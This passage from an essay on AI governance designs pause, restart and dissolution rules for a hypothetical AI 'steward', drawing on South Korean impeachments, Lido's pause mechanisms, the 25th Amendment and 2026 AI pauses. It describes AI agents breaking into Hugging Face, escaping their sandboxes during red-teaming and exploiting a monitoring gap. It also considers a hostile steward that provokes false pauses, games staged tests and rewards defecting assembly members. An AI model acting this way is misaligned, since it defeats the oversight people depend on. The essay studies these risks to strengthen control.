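Pause-holders can also gain by threatening a pause without starting one. Suppose that each day without the steward does 1 unit of harm to the public. If everybody believes that three pause-holders will start a 14-day pause unless their demand is met, giving in does less harm than refusing whenever meeting the demand would do less than 14 units of harm. If there seems to be only a 50% chance that they mean it, the limit is 7 units. If nothing stops them from repeating the pause, they can threaten to halt the steward for a year, and the limit rises to 365 units if everybody believes them.

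A steward that cared about the public's welfare might make this calculation and give in to the threat. One region would then get a new hospital ahead of another that needed it more, without a pause or a vote, and perhaps without any record. Quotas limit how large a demand three people can enforce, but not how often they can make one, because they use up no signatures when the steward gives in.

A better defence is for the steward never to bargain over a pause and to publish every message it receives from a pause-holder. But some threats to pause are proper oversight. A pause-holder is doing her job if she threatens to sign a pause unless the steward repairs a fault in its water controls. If she demands more water for her own region during a drought, she could be correcting an injustice or causing one. Publishing the demand at least lets the assembly judge which it is.

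Repeated threats to pause also become the kind of steering Yudkowsky warned against, because without a limit on pauses, three pause-holders could reject the steward's conduct 26 times a year.

### South Korea's impeachments

South Korean legislators can benefit from suspending an official even if they later lose the case. Under Article 65 of the constitution, the National Assembly can impeach senior officials for breaking the law in office. Impeachment suspends the official immediately, until the Constitutional Court rules. Suspending a minister, a prosecutor or the head of an agency requires votes from 151 of the 300 members, and suspending the president requires 200. Removal requires votes from six of the Court's nine judges.

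The system therefore has two levels, like the example scheme, but starting a suspension takes a parliamentary majority, and the Assembly cannot extend one. Article 65 sets no limit on the number of motions. The Court is supposed to rule within 180 days.

Yoon Suk Yeol, whose attempt at martial law was described earlier, became president in 2022, while the opposition Democratic Party controlled the Assembly. The party proposed 29 impeachment motions against 23 officials in about two years, according to *Reflecting on the Eighth Dismissal of an Impeachment Petition*, a critical column in The Asia Business Daily. Assembly members had proposed only 21 in the previous 74 years. Thirteen of the 29 passed, the first in February 2023 and the last in December 2024.

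| Official | Days suspended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Interior minister | 167 | Reinstated |
| Prosecutor Ahn Dong-wan | 252 | Reinstated |
| Prosecutor Son Jun-sung | 594 | Reinstated |
| Prosecutor Lee Jung-seop | 272 | Reinstated |
| Head of the broadcasting regulator | 174 | Reinstated |
| Head of the state audit board and three prosecutors | 98 each | All reinstated |
| National police chief | 371 | Removed |
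| Justice minister | 119 | Reinstated |
| President Yoon | 111 | Removed |
| Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, as acting president | 87 | Reinstated |

The eleven officials who got their jobs back had lost a combined 2,057 days, more than five and a half years. Four of the thirteen cases overran the 180-day limit, so a deadline for the reviewing body is a weak safeguard if nothing happens when it passes.

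### The dispute over Han Duck-soo

Han became acting president when the Assembly suspended Yoon on 14 December 2024. He then refused to appoint three judges the Assembly had approved for vacancies on the Constitutional Court. On 27 December the Assembly impeached him too. All 192 members present voted in favour, while the 108 members of Yoon's People Power Party boycotted the vote.

The 192 votes were enough only if Han counted as a cabinet member. The Speaker ruled that he still did, so the threshold was 151. Yoon's party argued that anyone doing the president's job had the president's protection, so the threshold should be 200.

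The Court reinstated Han on 24 March 2025. Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* reports that five judges found the grounds insufficient and one voted to remove him. All six accepted the lower threshold. The other two held that the motion had needed two-thirds, and Kyunghyang Shinmun quotes their view that an acting president is in a "position equivalent to the president".

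A steward's mandate could leave a similar gap if it didn't set the number of signatures needed to halt whatever replaced the steward during a pause, whether human caretakers or a simpler backup system. Whoever presided over the assembly might then choose the rule that suited them.

Four days after the vote that suspended Han, his successor as acting president, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two of the three judges, bringing the Court from six members to eight. Both new judges took part in the ruling on Han. One cast the only vote to remove him, and the other thought the motion had needed 200 votes. Both appointments stood after Han returned. Whatever the merits of those appointments, people have a reason to start a pause when the caretaker can fill lasting posts during it, even if the assembly later finds the pause baseless.

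### Was it abuse?

After the ruling on Han, the presidential office called the impeachments "reckless and malicious political attacks", The Korea Times (2025) reported. The Asia Business Daily's columnist gave examples of careless work. One motion accused a prosecutor of speaking at a press conference he had not attended, and when the Court asked for evidence, the Democrats asked the Court to obtain it. The columnist concluded that the Democrats knew they would lose and had another purpose.

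The Democrats replied that the officials had broken the law. The Asia Business Daily quoted their spokesman as saying that the Court had confirmed some illegal acts by the head of the audit board, though none serious enough for removal. Four of the five judges who found insufficient grounds against Han also agreed that he had acted unlawfully over the appointments.

Four judges voted to remove Ahn Dong-wan and four to remove the head of the broadcasting regulator, so neither motion was frivolous. But the Court unanimously reinstated the interior minister, the head of the audit board and the three prosecutors suspended with him. Nobody outside the party can know whether it expected to win those cases. A party that expected to lose could still keep an opponent out of office for months, because it could suspend an official with only its own votes, without the proof of a grave offence required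 for removal.

Yoon had cited the frequent impeachments as one justification for martial law. The Court rejected that justification when it removed him on 4 April 2025. In the translation *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the judges find that the Assembly's motions had not created a grave crisis, and that even an unlawful use of its powers would have called for ordinary constitutional remedies. A steward needs the same rule. If pause-holders abuse their power, the assembly and the courts should deal with them while the steward stays paused.

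### A threat against the chief justice

South Korea's Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025. In August 2026, Chief Justice Cho Hee-dae nominated a judge for a vacant seat without the president's agreement. The president asked for another name, and Cho refused in September. The party then renewed a threat to impeach him that it had first made in May 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Korea’s ruling party wants to impeach Chief Justice Jo Hee-de*. The party accuses him of siding with people involved in martial law and argues that removing him would restore judicial independence.

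Some supporters have openly argued that suspension is useful in itself. The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Impeachment to suspend chief justice is an abuse of power* reports a Democratic lawmaker's argument that merely keeping Cho out of routine judicial appointments until the Constitutional Court ruled would bring tangible benefits. It also cites a 2025 warning from the court's own research institute that automatic suspension could become a way for the majority to control state affairs.

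By late November the threat had still not led Cho to offer another candidate. The party planned to vote by the end of December, according to The Korea Times' *Ruling party outlines grounds to impeach chief justice* (2026). On 4 December, 46 chief judges met in Seoul and opposed the plan, as The Korea Times reported in *Chief judges nationwide 'firmly oppose' ruling party's push to impeach chief justice* (2026).

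The South Korean cases involve individual officials whose deputies could step in. A steward may have no deputy, so threatening to halt it could extract larger concessions. But suspending an official requires the votes of at least half of an elected parliament, and a majority that size could obstruct a government in many other ways.

### Lido's one-use pause

The cryptocurrency service Lido limits repeated pauses much more strictly. In an emergency, any three members of a six-person committee could use a program called GateSeal to halt customers' withdrawals immediately. The holders of Lido's LDO token, who govern the service, needed several days to do the same by vote.

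Lido's *GateSeal* explains the safeguards. Each GateSeal worked only once and expired within a year if unused. The committee could not choose the length of the pause, which was fixed in advance at no more than 14 days. At worst, a corrupt committee could block withdrawals for 14 days, and the token holders could vote to end the pause sooner. If they did nothing, withdrawals resumed automatically.

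Lido set the length of its pause at twice the voting period plus one day, so that token holders could vote again if too few took part the first time. When the voting period grew from three days to five in 2025, the formula gave 11 days (2 × 5 + 1). The pause had previously lasted six days, according to *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026*. The example scheme's 14 days also include time for a second vote.

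GateSeal had to be replaced every year, which the forum proposal *CircuitBreaker* describes as an "inconvenience bomb" meant to push Lido towards a permanent solution. Someone had to install and check each new GateSeal, and the token holders had to vote twice. A single GateSeal could also cover several parts of the software. Lido's *Transition from GateSeals to CircuitBreaker* points out that if the committee used it to pause one part, it could no longer pause the others.

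In May 2026 the token holders voted for a permanent replacement called CircuitBreaker, with 54.32 million tokens in favour and none against. It removed the expiry date and the need for a new program after every pause, but kept a single-use limit. According to Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, a committee that pauses one part of the software loses its power over that part until the token holders vote to restore it, but keeps its power over the other parts.

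The pause now lasts 21 days. That allows for two five-day votes, a compulsory wait of at least four days before a decision takes effect, and a week for analysis and preparation.

A committee must also send a practice signal, called a heartbeat, at least once a year or lose its authority. A similar drill would be useful for a steward's pause-holders. If two of the twelve became unreachable without anyone noticing, the chance of missing a real emergency would rise from 0.02% to 0.16% on the earlier estimates.

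CircuitBreaker still allows one kind of repetition, in which a committee pauses the parts assigned to it one after another. *What the vote is about*, a guide to the vote to put the change into effect, assigns five parts to one committee and six to another. Five pauses in a row would last 105 days unless the token holders intervened. Similarly, pause-holders who could halt a steward's functions separately might stop electricity planning one month and water the next. A limit on pausing each function therefore needs a limit on total pausing as well.

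Lido's experience provides little evidence about how well single use prevents abuse. Nobody triggered a GateSeal in its first three years, so no committee tried to repeat a pause.

### Leaving room for a second emergency

If three pause-holders used up the whole panel's power, nobody could stop the steward in a second emergency a week later. A hostile steward might cause a harmless-looking fault to provoke a pause, wait for it to end and then act. If the assembly had to restore the power, 150 members who wanted to protect the steward could refuse. The power should return automatically once the assembly has voted on the pause, or a reserve panel should hold it until then.

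Personal quotas are safer because they disable only the people who signed. But in an obvious emergency, eight or nine of the twelve would probably want to sign, and if all of those signatures counted against their quotas, there might not be three people left for a second pause. Only the three signatures that start a pause should count.

Another possibility is to require more signatures for each repeat, for example three for the first pause in a year, five for the second, seven for the third and nine for the fourth. The table shows the chance of missing a real emergency under each rule if, as before, each eligible pause-holder has a 0.7 probability of signing.

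| Pause within the year | One signature each per year | Rising threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Second | 0.4% | 0.95% |
| Third | 7% | 12% |
| Fourth | 66% | 51% |

Under either rule, a second pause is almost as reliable as the first, but a fourth is very unreliable. Both rules stop small factions about equally well, since three people can impose only one pause. After four pauses, however, the quota leaves nobody who can sign another until the year is over, while a rising threshold could be capped at nine signatures.

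To avoid penalizing honest alarms, a pause could count towards the quota or the higher threshold only if the assembly votes it down. If the assembly upheld three pauses in one year, a fourth would still need three signatures. The threshold could also fall again over time, as Ackerman proposed for emergencies that a government declares anew. But a steward with enough allies in the assembly could get sound pauses rejected, making the next one harder to start. Capping the threshold at seven signatures would limit the damage.

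A fixed waiting period is cruder. With 60 days between pauses, a faction could still keep the steward off for 14 days in every 74, or 19% of the time, and nobody could stop the steward during the wait. If there is one incident a week and 1 in 100 is real, the chance of a real emergency during the wait is about 8%. The chance is probably higher just after a pause, because the problem that prompted it may not be fixed. Requiring five signatures for a pause during the wait would be better than forbidding one.

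The scheme could also require new grounds for each repeat. This would stop three people from using the same complaint 26 times, but determined opponents can usually find another complaint. In the dispute over Cho, the opposition accused the Democrats of choosing impeachment first and looking for grounds afterwards. The head of the Democrats' task force acknowledged that the allegations might not be serious enough individually but said they were serious enough together. A strict rule could also block a justified pause if the steward resumed with an old fault still unrepaired, so "new grounds" should include evidence that a repair has failed.

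Somebody has to decide whether the grounds for a pause are new. The Asia Business Daily's columnist proposed a preliminary review of impeachment petitions, like the one for ordinary constitutional complaints. Reviewing a pause before it starts would take too long, but independent judges could check the written grounds within two days of the halt and end the pause if it merely repeated a rejected complaint. The judges would need to leave the technical evidence to the investigators, because two days is too short to assess it.

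The assembly's power to lift a pause early needs a similar restriction. If 151 members could end a pause on day 2, a steward with a loyal majority could resume work before anyone had examined its records. The rules could require 180 votes to lift a pause before the investigators' first report and 151 afterwards. Once the assembly had lifted a pause, the pause-holders would have to cite something new to start another.

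### Penalties and honest alarms

None of these limits punishes someone who signs in bad faith. Under a quota, a pause-holder who took a bribe to halt the steward would at worst lose their signature for the year. A review after each pause could instead remove people who had abused their position.

The objection is that fear of such a review would also deter honest people, and the earlier estimates suggest that even a little fear would do harm. In those estimates, false pauses and missed emergencies each cause about half of the expected harm. Even penalties that prevented every false pause would do more harm than good if they lowered the chance that a pause-holder signs in a real emergency from 70% to below about 68%.

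That calculation leaves out deliberate obstruction, which is the main reason to have penalties. It is a strong argument against punishing mistakes, but not against punishing someone who forges evidence, sells a signature or demands a private favour. The reviewers should have to prove one of these acts, and a false alarm should not count as proof. They should be independent of the assembly, where the steward's supporters might want to make an example of anyone who signed. Until they decide, the accused could lose the right to sign but keep their pay and post.

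Reviewers could also examine real emergencies in which too few people signed. At present the scheme exposes only those who sign to blame, so a pause-holder worried about blame is safest doing nothing. Asking everyone for written reasons would weaken that incentive. But reviewers should do no more than ask, because fear of blame could also lead pause-holders to sign without cause. If it raised the chance of their doing so from 5% to 10%, false pauses would increase from about one a year to nearly six.

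## From pause to restart or dissolution

A limit on repeated pauses doesn't settle how a single long pause should end. A majority of the assembly may want to keep the steward off when too few members are willing to dissolve it. In the example scheme, this happens whenever 151 to 224 of the 300 members oppose the steward.

### The gap between the two levels

The table assumes that everyone who votes to extend the pause would also vote for dissolution, and that nobody changes sides.

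| Members against the steward | Extensions that pass | Steward returns |
|---|---|---|
| 150 or fewer | None | Day 14 |
| 151–179 | First | Day 74 |
| 180–209 | First and second | Day 134 |
| 210–224 | All three | Day 194 |
| 225 or more | All three | Never, if the first dissolution vote comes by day 14 |

The third extension has the support of 195 members (65%) and fails by 15 votes, so the steward returns to work on day 134 with all its powers. A dissolution would have failed by 30 votes. The 105 members who wanted the steward back get everything they asked for, and the scheme does not require them to offer a compromise.

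Real divisions would be less neat, because some members will want more time to investigate but won't want to end the mandate. If 230 members back the pause throughout but only 190 would vote for dissolution, the steward stays off until day 194 and then restarts anyway.

Even with 225 members against the steward, the first dissolution vote must take place by day 14, about a week after the investigators' first report, or the steward will restart before the second vote. With so little time to decide, unsure members would have a reason to vote yes just to keep the option of dissolution open. The first vote would then be weak evidence of what they believed.

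A simple fix is to keep the steward halted until the second vote if the first succeeds, no matter when the first takes place. The assembly could then wait for a full inquiry and vote on day 100, and the steward would stay off until day 280. The drawback is that caretakers would govern for another three months.

If the steward stayed off by default, the gap would remain, because the same 195 members could keep it off for years with 30 fewer votes than a dissolution requires.

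### The 25th Amendment

The United States has had a complete two-level rule since 1967, when the 25th Amendment to its Constitution took effect. Section 4 covers a president who cannot do the job and is unable or unwilling to admit it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the 15 executive departments declare in writing that the president is unable to serve. The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
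2. The president can reply in writing that no inability exists. He then resumes his powers unless the vice president and a majority of the department heads repeat their declaration within four days.
3. If they repeat it, Congress has 21 days to decide. If it is not in session, it must first assemble within 48 hours.
4. If two-thirds of both houses find the president unable to serve, the vice president stays in charge. Otherwise the president returns, even if Congress never votes.

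Nine people can therefore keep a president who contests the decision out of power for 25 days, or 27 if Congress has to assemble. If every member votes, keeping him out longer takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so 34 senators can bring him back.

Even the two-thirds vote doesn't end his presidency. He can declare himself fit again at any time, which restarts the four-day and 21-day periods. Removing him permanently requires a simple majority of the House to impeach him and two-thirds of the Senate to convict him, so a long suspension takes more House votes than permanent removal. That is tolerable because suspension is meant for incapacity, while impeachment is for serious misconduct. But with a steward, the same fault could justify either a longer pause or dissolution, and members would be tempted to choose whichever took fewer votes.

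Nobody has ever used Section 4 of the 25th Amendment. When a gunman wounded Ronald Reagan in March 1981, White House aides prepared the papers, but no one signed them. On 12 January 2021, six days after the attack on the Capitol, the House voted 223 to 205 to urge Vice President Mike Pence to use Section 4 against Donald Trump. Pence had already refused, arguing that it was meant for incapacity, not punishment. Presidents have used Section 3, which lets them hand over power voluntarily, but only for a few hours during medical procedures.

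This record may only mean that few presidents since 1967 have been clearly disabled for long, but the design also discourages use. The vice president must take part and may look like a usurper for doing so. The department heads owe their jobs to the president, who can dismiss them on his return. Congress may assign their role to another body, but it has never created one. The example scheme doesn't require any particular pause-holder's signature. To keep the pause-holders from depending on the steward as the cabinet depends on the president, the steward should have no say in who they are, what they earn or how long they serve.

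The amendment doesn't limit repeated declarations either. If Congress sided with the president, the same nine people could send a new declaration the next day and suspend him for up to another 25 days. In practice he would probably dismiss the department heads first, though he couldn't dismiss the vice president. Letting a steward dismiss pause-holders would also protect it from repeated pauses, but it could then prevent justified pauses too.

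### Four restart rules

When a president returns by default, nobody has to show that he has recovered. The same is true of a steward that resumes when the pause expires. A scheme could use any of four restart rules, or combine them.

| Rule | What brings the steward back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The deadline passes | The fault may still be there |
| By vote | 151 of 300 members agree | 150 absences keep it off |
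| On a safety case | Reviewers accept evidence that it is safe | Reviewers may be unable to judge the evidence |
| In stages | Each trial succeeds | A patient steward may behave well until the last stage |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. For a steward, the case would have to explain what went wrong, what engineers changed and why the same fault won't recur elsewhere.

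How much evidence is enough depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose that after a repair there is an even chance that the fault is still there. An independent test passes 10% of faulty stewards and 95% of sound ones. After n tests with no failures, the chance that the fault remains is

0.1ⁿ / (0.1ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ)

The chance that the steward is unsound is 9.5% after it passes one test, 1.1% after two and about 1 in 8,000 after four. Under the earlier estimates of harm, restarting is better than another 60 days of pause only if that chance is below about 1 in 2,300, so the steward would have to pass four tests. If people depended on the steward so heavily that the limit was 1 in 11, two would be enough. Requiring four would also delay the restart of a sound steward 19% of the time, because it would fail at least one.

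The four tests must actually be independent, because a steward that recognised them as tests could pass them all even if the fault remained. A staged restart makes this harder because each stage is real work, but a steward that expected to regain full power at the end would still have a reason to behave well until then.

The order in which the steward resumes its functions should depend on the suspected fault. After an honest error in taxation, it could resume running water and power first, because people need them most. If it may be hostile, it should resume running them last, after it has spent weeks on work that people can check and undo, such as drafting bus timetables.

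Existing AI rules offer little guidance on when a halted system may resume, and none of the forty instruments in Perez's survey covers the question fully. The companies and officials who restarted AI systems in 2026 had to work out the conditions as they went.

### The return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to bar foreign nationals from both, which led it to withdraw them from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had so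 far offered only verbal evidence. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including competitors' models, could do the same. Anthropic still trained a filter to block the technique. It said the filter worked more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

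On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

The government decided on both the halt and the restart, but most of the published evidence came from the company that wanted its product back in service. Perez notes that the directive remains unpublished. An assembly that restarted a steward this way would be asking the public to trust an agreement between the steward's engineers and a few officials. It could instead publish the safety case, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

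The version with fewer safeguards came back first because its users were few and vetted. A steward could similarly return first to regions with engineers able to check its decisions, even if other regions needed it more.

The dispute also led Anthropic and several partners to start drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. They propose scoring a bypass on how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If the assembly agreed on a similar scale for a steward's faults before any pause, members could argue about the evidence without also arguing about the standard.

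Fable 5's users had an easier wait than a steward's citizens would. Anthropic's other models kept running, and customers could switch to them.

### How OpenAI restarted its training

OpenAI's pauses are a closer match for a long inquiry, although they halted the development of AI models rather than a service that people relied on. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed further changes. Safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the more secure systems.

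For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted it because the new safety and security requirements were in place. A few smaller experiments were still on hold in September.

One of the new controls reverses the burden of proof. When monitoring produces a top-priority alert, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The same rule could apply to each function of a restarted steward for its first few months.

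A second pause began on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributed it to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

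Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their enclosures and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

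OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

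In both pauses, one company decided to stop, chose the repairs, judged whether they worked and decided to start again. The company could act quickly, and using its strongest agents to search for flaws was a demanding test. But a company under pressure to release products may be too easily satisfied. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the second restart, argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, and described full safety cases as something to work towards. By November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. Outside review would have to be compulsory for a steward, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group "may" review these decisions and that a committee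 of its foundation's board may oversee them.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. Six weeks is therefore a minimum, whereas every deadline in the example scheme is a maximum, which protects people from caretakers who want to stay. A steward's pause could also have a minimum to prevent a hasty restart, with no early restart before the investigators' first report.

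### Ways out of a deadlock

None of these cases involved a divided assembly. Lido, the cryptocurrency service with the one-use pause, designed two committees for when its normal decision-makers cannot act. The committees are part of Dual Governance, a system that gives depositors a say over decisions by LDO token holders.

According to Lido's *Dual Governance 101*, depositors object to a decision by locking their deposit tokens. If they lock 1% of all deposits, the decision waits at least five extra days, and the wait grows to 45 days at 10%. If 10% is still locked when the wait ends, no decision can take effect until the objectors have withdrawn their money.

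This protects depositors, but in an emergency, GateSeal's temporary pause on withdrawals could expire while objections prevented the token holders from extending it. In that case, the Reseal Committee can extend the pause indefinitely. This takes five of six signatures, compared with three of six to start a GateSeal pause, so even in a small committee, extending a pause requires more agreement than starting one.

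A steward's scheme could let pause-holders extend a pause if the assembly could not meet. Lido's five-sixths threshold would require ten of the twelve holders to sign, and on the earlier estimates that many would sign in only a quarter of real emergencies. A threshold of seven would be met in 88% of them. The extension should also end as soon as the assembly can meet, because an indefinite pause would let seven people do what is meant to require 225.

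Reseal makes a worse deadlock possible. If the pause keeps objectors from withdrawing, and no decision can take effect until they withdraw, nobody can lift the pause by ordinary means. To break such a deadlock after a long paralysis, Lido's Tiebreaker Committee can reopen withdrawals or carry out a stuck decision. It has 17 members from outside Lido in three groups: five from the wider Ethereum community, five software builders and seven operators of the network's computers. Each of the first two groups needs three signatures to approve an action, the operators need five, and at least two groups must approve.

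Six people can thus be enough, but only certain groups of six qualify. If each member has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that the compromised members could act on their own is about 0.008%. If any six of the 17 could act, it would be about 0.5%, or 60 times higher.

For a steward, the groups might be judges, engineers and mayors. They would act only if a majority of the assembly still supported the pause when an extension failed, as the 195 members did on day 134. They could choose between one more extension and a staged return, but they could not dissolve the steward, since a handful of outsiders would then have more power than 224 elected or appointed members. Even with this limited role, a faction that expected the tiebreakers to take its side would have no reason to compromise before they stepped in.

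### Forcing a choice between amendment and return

The assembly could also break the deadlock itself. If a dissolution vote fails but a majority opposes an unconditional restart, members would have to choose between restarting the steward as it was or with a narrower mandate. Whichever option got 151 votes would take effect.

Suppose that of the 195 members against the steward, 120 want dissolution and 75 would accept a narrower mandate without control of electricity. The other 105 members want the steward back unchanged. Under the example scheme, it returns unchanged on day 134. If members had to choose between an unchanged return and the narrower mandate, the narrower mandate would win by 195 to 105, provided those who wanted dissolution took it as second best. Some of them may prefer to let the steward fail again, hoping that the next crisis will lead to its dissolution. If 45 of them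 vote for an unchanged return, the narrower mandate gets 150 votes and loses.

A forced choice would let 151 members make an amendment that otherwise takes 225, so three pause-holders and a bare majority could start a pause just to reach that vote. Several limits would help. The choice could arise only after at least 180 members had voted for dissolution. The investigators would draft the narrower mandate from their findings. It could remove powers but never add them or weaken oversight, and it would expire after a year unless the assembly confirmed it by the normal threshold for removing powers.

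### What protects the people who voted against it

When a dissolution vote fails, the steward goes back to governing the people who tried to end it. Suppose 200 members voted for dissolution. The steward may now decide where their constituents' hospitals go and whether their relatives get housing. It could treat them badly even without wanting revenge. By Clark's argument about vetoes, a steward that is sure of its goals gains from making another vote less likely, and it could do that by quietly rewarding members who change sides.

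The restored steward should be free to defend its record in public and correct false claims about it. It should not be allowed to use anyone's vote, signature or testimony as a reason for any decision. This ban would be hard to enforce, because a capable steward can nearly always give another reason.

Auditors could look for patterns instead. Suppose each of the 300 members represents one district, and the quantity of medicine delivered per person normally varies between districts with a standard deviation of 10% of the average. Comparing the 200 districts whose members opposed the steward with the other 100, the standard error of the difference is

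10 × √(1/200 + 1/100) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

A test at the usual level of statistical significance would detect a 4-point shortfall in the opponents' districts about nine times in ten. It would usually miss a 1-point shortfall, or a much larger one aimed at a single town.

Individuals therefore need a different safeguard. The twelve pause-holders and 300 assembly members are few enough for human officials to handle every decision that concerns them and their families, including taxes, medical care and police investigations. Their districts have too many residents for that, but those residents could have a right of appeal to human judges.

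A secret ballot would help less than it does in ordinary politics. A superintelligence could probably infer most votes from speeches and earlier behaviour, while constituents could no longer hold their members to account. A secret ballot also couldn't hide the pause-holders, who have to defend their written reasons.

Engineers and auditors who testify have less public standing than assembly members and may be easier to harm. For technical staff in an AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel that must resolve their concerns as well as record them. A representative would speak for each dissenter to keep their identity hidden. She also suggests extending legal protection to anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely, instead of requiring a substantial and specific danger. That broader standard would matter a great deal after a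 failed dissolution vote, because the steward's supporters could cite the result as proof that there had been no danger. The representative should also rewrite each statement before the steward can read it, since the steward might recognise the author from a few sentences.
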